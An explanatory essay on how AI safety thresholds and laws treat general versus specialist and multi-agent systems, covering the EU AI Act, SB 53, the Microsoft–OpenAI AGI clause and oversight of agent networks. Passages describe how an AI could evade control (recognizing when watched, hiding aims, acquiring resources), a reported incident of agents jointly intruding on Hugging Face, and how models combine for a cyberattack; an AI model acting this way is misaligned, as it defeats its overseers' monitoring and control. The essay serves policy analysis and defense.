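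The suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It equals 2 to the power of the model's average log loss in bits per unit of text. For example, a model that gives every correct next word a probability of 1/8 has a log loss of 3 bits per word and a perplexity of 8.

Perplexity is based on the average loss over all the test text, so it can hide a large change in one domain. Suppose chemistry makes up 1 percent of the text, and a new model's log loss there falls by a full bit per word, with no change elsewhere. The average loss falls by 0.01 bits, and perplexity by only about 0.7 percent. Perplexity also measures one model's predictions, not what a group of agents can do together. Since language models already predict text better than people, developers can't simply set a safety threshold at the human score.

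Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. A general limit of this kind could be useful alongside thresholds for particular dangers, but it would be a poor replacement for them.

### What the laws cover

GovAI describes company policies as a foundation for the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Unlike the company policies, these laws often apply their rules on catastrophic risk only to general models.

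The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The same model must perform all of these tasks, so this is a single-system definition. The model only has to be competent, so it doesn't have to match experts. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude large models that can only transcribe speech or play games from this category.

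The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. The threshold applies to each model separately. Three models that each took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train would all be below it, although together they took 1.5 × 10²⁵. The Act also regulates AI systems, which can contain several models, but most of its obligations for systems depend on what the system is for, such as hiring or medical care.

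SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The law defines catastrophic risk by specific dangers. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A frontier model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

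The condition therefore has two parts. If Frontier(m) means that m is a frontier model, the law is concerned with cases where

∃m (Frontier(m) and ∃c Reaches(m, c)).

A small biology model that could help someone build a weapon would satisfy the second part but not the first. The lawmakers' choice is practical because developers can count arithmetic operations much more easily than they can measure danger, and few small companies have to comply. However, it can leave a dangerous specialized model outside the law.

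OpenAI has a separate policy for these legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May to explain how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on the compute thresholds in law. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds can therefore cover a model that the law doesn't cover.

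Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act makes any duty depend on reaching AGI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, does define superintelligence. The definition covers AI that can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that evade human control. It also covers AI that someone could easily modify to do all three.

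The bill's definition requires one AI to have all three features, so it is best read as describing a single system, with "most" in place of "every". But "artificial intelligence" has no plural, so lawyers could argue that it includes a network of agents. The words "easily be modified" would strengthen that argument if connecting the agents took little work. The bill would also require developers of very large models to take part in a federal testing program, whether or not anyone had built superintelligence.

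### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

The best-known threshold that did depend on AGI was in a commercial contract. Microsoft invested in OpenAI from 2019 and received rights to its technology, but those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built it. OpenAI's description of this arrangement defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system" that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, while the Charter uses the plural "systems". The singular suggests that one system has to meet the definition, so a collection of specialized systems might have counted as AGI under the Charter but not under the terms with Microsoft.

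In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate $100 billion in profits. The test adds up profits across products, so five specialized systems that each made $20 billion would meet it. A general system would not meet it if OpenAI gave the system away, however capable it was.

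In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would now last until 2032 and include models built after AGI.

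The panel removed a conflict of interest, because OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of a claim that could free it from payments. But the experts would still have had the difficult task of deciding whether several systems could qualify together, which work to count and which people to compare the systems with. The companies didn't publish a definition that answered these questions.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft reaffirmed that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had met it were unchanged. In April they changed the agreement again and made OpenAI's payments independent of its technical progress. Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era five months later, but his remark had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

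The companies may have had several commercial reasons for the change, so it doesn't prove that an AGI threshold can't work. But this threshold made a great deal of money depend on a disputed term, and each side stood to gain from a different interpretation. A fixed date or a cap on payments is much easier to enforce. Safety policies can't substitute a date for a dangerous-capability threshold, but they can at least avoid delaying safeguards until a system is judged to be AGI.

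### Does a catastrophe require general ability?

A specialized AI system can be enough to cause a catastrophe when a person supplies the other skills. Someone who wants to attack a power network already has a motive and a plan, and can rent computers and ask other people for help. If the only skill they lack is finding flaws in software, a program that can do only that may be enough. Safeguards that applied only to systems that could do everything would therefore come too late.

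The case of Astra supports this view. OpenAI classed it as Critical in cybersecurity while experts still disagreed about whether it was AGI. It did poorly on some tests of professional work, so a safety threshold that required a high score in every domain would not have applied to it.

Loss of control is a different kind of danger because an AI that acted against its developers' wishes might have no human helper, so it would need more abilities of its own. It might have to recognize when people were watching, hide its aims, obtain money and computing power, and recover when a plan failed. A protein-folding program, however good, can do none of this. People who worry mainly about loss of control therefore have good reason to look for broad ability and autonomy in one agent.

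This argument justifies a threshold based on a combination of abilities, but not one based on either strict definition. An agent could evade control and still be worse than experts at tax law, organic synthesis and most other professions. It might not need to be the best at any of the relevant skills. Moderate ability at all of them could be more dangerous than excellence at one, yet an agent with moderate ability would stay below high thresholds set separately for each skill.

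OpenAI partly accounts for such combinations. If a model can carry out long sequences of actions without human direction and also reaches High or Critical in any tracked area, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model itself acts harmfully. Google combines stealth and situational awareness in one tracked level. According to the summary of version 3.1, Google also merged misalignment and machine-learning research into one risk domain, which makes sense if a model that does AI research is also well placed to interfere with it.

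Several agents might also have, between them, the abilities needed to escape control. The Hugging Face intrusion that Imas and colleagues describe shows that agents can act together without anyone setting them up as a team. It is weaker evidence about collections of specialists, because the agents had similar skills and were working on similar tests. A group that had to survive for months would also face the usual coordination problems.

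The case for acting on specialist systems is stronger because it needs fewer assumptions. A company can apply safeguards to a dangerous specialist system and still watch for the mix of abilities that would make an agent hard to control. If it waits until a system is general, it will act too late to protect against either danger.

### When nobody can rule a capability out

Even when a threshold covers only one capability, a company must choose what its tests have to show. It can apply safeguards once tests show that a model has the capability, or it can apply them unless tests show that the model lacks it. The two rules differ only when the results are inconclusive, because then only the second requires safeguards.

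Anthropic followed the second rule on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic had ruled out this ability for all its earlier models. It could not do so for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution, though it hadn't determined that the model had the ability.

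The evidence included a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet, but a score on a written plan doesn't show that anyone could carry it out. If Anthropic had waited for proof that they could, it would have released the model with weaker protections while researchers looked for a safe way to test this.

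The new measures made the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) harder to steal and blocked a narrow range of requests about such weapons. Anthropic didn't apply them to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and it concluded that Opus 4 didn't need the next level of safeguards. The precaution therefore applied only where the evidence had become uncertain.

OpenAI did something similar with Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, but it didn't conclude that Astra had reached the threshold until September 1. In the meantime, according to OpenAI, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and ran the model's workloads under its strictest security rules. After the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, it had also paused one kind of training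 on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold.

A false alarm can also delay useful products and lead a model to refuse legitimate requests from biologists or security engineers. The second rule makes most sense where a missed danger could kill thousands of people and the safeguards are narrow enough to leave most users unaffected. It makes less sense as a general rule for AGI, because nobody can show that a system has none of the abilities that might matter.

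OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes extending the burden of proof to training. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI thinks developers should have such documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it regards a full safety case as an aspiration for now.

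### Three models that pass separately

Shifting the burden of proof doesn't help if evaluators ask about the wrong thing. Suppose a cyberattack has three stages, a policy sets its threshold at a 50 percent chance of completing all three, and the stages are independent. Three invented models have these success rates:

| | Find a flaw | Exploit it | Avoid detection | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
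| Model X | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 5.4% |
| Model Y | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 5.4% |
| Model Z | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 5.4% |
| Best model at each stage | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 72.9% |

Each model alone is far below the threshold, and any two together complete only 24.3 percent of attacks, but all three together complete 72.9 percent. Transfers of work between models may sometimes fail, but if each of the two transfers succeeds 90 percent of the time, the three models still complete 59 percent of attacks. They stay above the threshold as long as each transfer succeeds at least 83 percent of the time.

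The attacker doesn't need a sophisticated selector, because the three stages are easy to tell apart. A person could copy the results from one model to the next. The three models might then fall outside a threshold that requires attacks "without human intervention", although the victim would suffer the same damage.

Whether a policy would cover a combination of models depends on who combines them. The answers below are interpretations, because none of the rules addresses this exact case.

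| Policy or law | One company offers the trio as a single agent | An outsider combines three companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | yes | only if testers put the other models in the harness |
| Google DeepMind's framework | yes, if Google tests the whole agent | only if testers put the other models in the harness |
| Anthropic's policy | probably, in a risk report | only if a report considers the other companies' models |
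| EU AI Act | possibly, if one model has systemic risk | possibly, if one model has systemic risk |
| SB 53 | only if at least one is a frontier model | only if at least one is a frontier model |

OpenAI's framework is clearest in the first case. It requires OpenAI to assess any agentic system that substantially extends the capability frontier, including important agents that OpenAI uses only internally. An agent would plainly qualify if it completed 73 percent of attacks and its best part alone completed about 5 percent.

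But the three models might reach users without being sold as one agent. Suppose OpenAI fine-tuned X, Y and Z from a model it had already placed below the High threshold. Such models ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capability has increased significantly, and each might look like a modest improvement in one skill.

Models from other companies are even harder to account for. When OpenAI's safety advisers assess existing risk, they review outside models that have crossed the thresholds. X, Y and Z haven't, so the advisers wouldn't review them. The requirement to use the best available harness could cover them, but only if OpenAI counts another company's model as part of a harness. The framework mentions tools but leaves this unclear.

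The EU's Code of Practice is more explicit, because it asks providers to consider a model's access to tools, including other AI models, as a source of systemic risk. This could reveal the danger if X's provider had to follow the Code and tested X with Y and Z. But if all three models were below the compute thresholds or too specialized to count as general-purpose, neither the EU's rules on systemic risk nor California's law would require anyone to look for it.

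Testing every combination isn't practical, because 30 models on the market would form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. A more manageable rule would be to test each new model with the best available partner for each stage where it is weak. If Z were the last of the three to appear, its developer would find the problem under this rule with a single combined test.

This rule puts the burden on the last developer to release a model. Z's developer would have to add safeguards or delay the release, while the developers of X and Y would not have to do anything, even though their models contribute as much to the attack. Sharing test results would let all three developers add protections, or let the developers of X and Y each restrict the stage of the attack that their model does best. Blocking any one of the three models would lower the attack's success rate to 24.3 percent.

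### Overseeing groups of agents

In "Distributional AGI Safety", Tomašev and colleagues propose overseeing the network of AI agents as well as each agent in it. They start from the patchwork hypothesis, that general intelligence could emerge from a group of agents that each pass their own tests. Their main proposal is a "sandbox economy", a market where agents can trade services under enforceable rules. The market can be fully or partly closed off from the outside world, so that people can check a harmful result before it spreads.

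Agents in this market would need stable identities and reputations, and their transactions would leave records that auditors could inspect. Automatic circuit breakers would stop activity that passed a danger limit, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. Monitors would look for clusters of agents whose joint abilities were growing quickly. In the example above, a monitor might notice that the same customer kept sending X's output to Y and Y's output to Z, even if each request looked harmless on its own.

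Tomašev and colleagues want to keep safeguards for individual agents, because a network is easier to oversee if its members resist malicious instructions and stop when told to. They also discuss liability and insurance, which would give the companies behind the agents a financial reason to prevent collective harm. Courts would still have to decide how to divide the blame when each agent had done only a small part of the work.

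OpenAI has already taken some measures that affect groups of agents. It says that after the Hugging Face incident, it removed potentially vulnerable services shared by its research workloads and strengthened the isolation between those workloads. This makes it harder for agents to find a common message board. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The new system examines the full sequence of activity, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. But a company can do this only in its own environment, and no developer can see all the traffic between its agents and those of its competitors.

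Such oversight is expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. If a job costs $10 with one large model and $9 with a network of specialists, monitoring only the network would raise its price to $10.80. Customers would then have a reason to choose the single model, or a network outside the monitored market. Adding the same 20 percent to both would keep the network cheaper, at $10.80 compared with $12 for the single model.

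Monitoring also raises transaction costs, on which the patchwork hypothesis depends. Identity checks, records and limits on trade would make it harder for agents to combine their skills, which would slow both useful and dangerous cooperation. A circuit breaker that stopped a suspected attack might also interrupt hospital deliveries handled by the same network. Whoever held the records would know a lot about other people's business, so the monitors would need oversight too.

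Building a full sandbox economy for every group of agents would be hard to justify, so it makes more sense to start with the groups whose failures could do the most harm, such as those with access to hacking tools, laboratory equipment or the training of new models. Companies could test each of these groups with the same shared memory, tools and permissions it will have in deployment, and test it again when someone adds an agent with a new skill.
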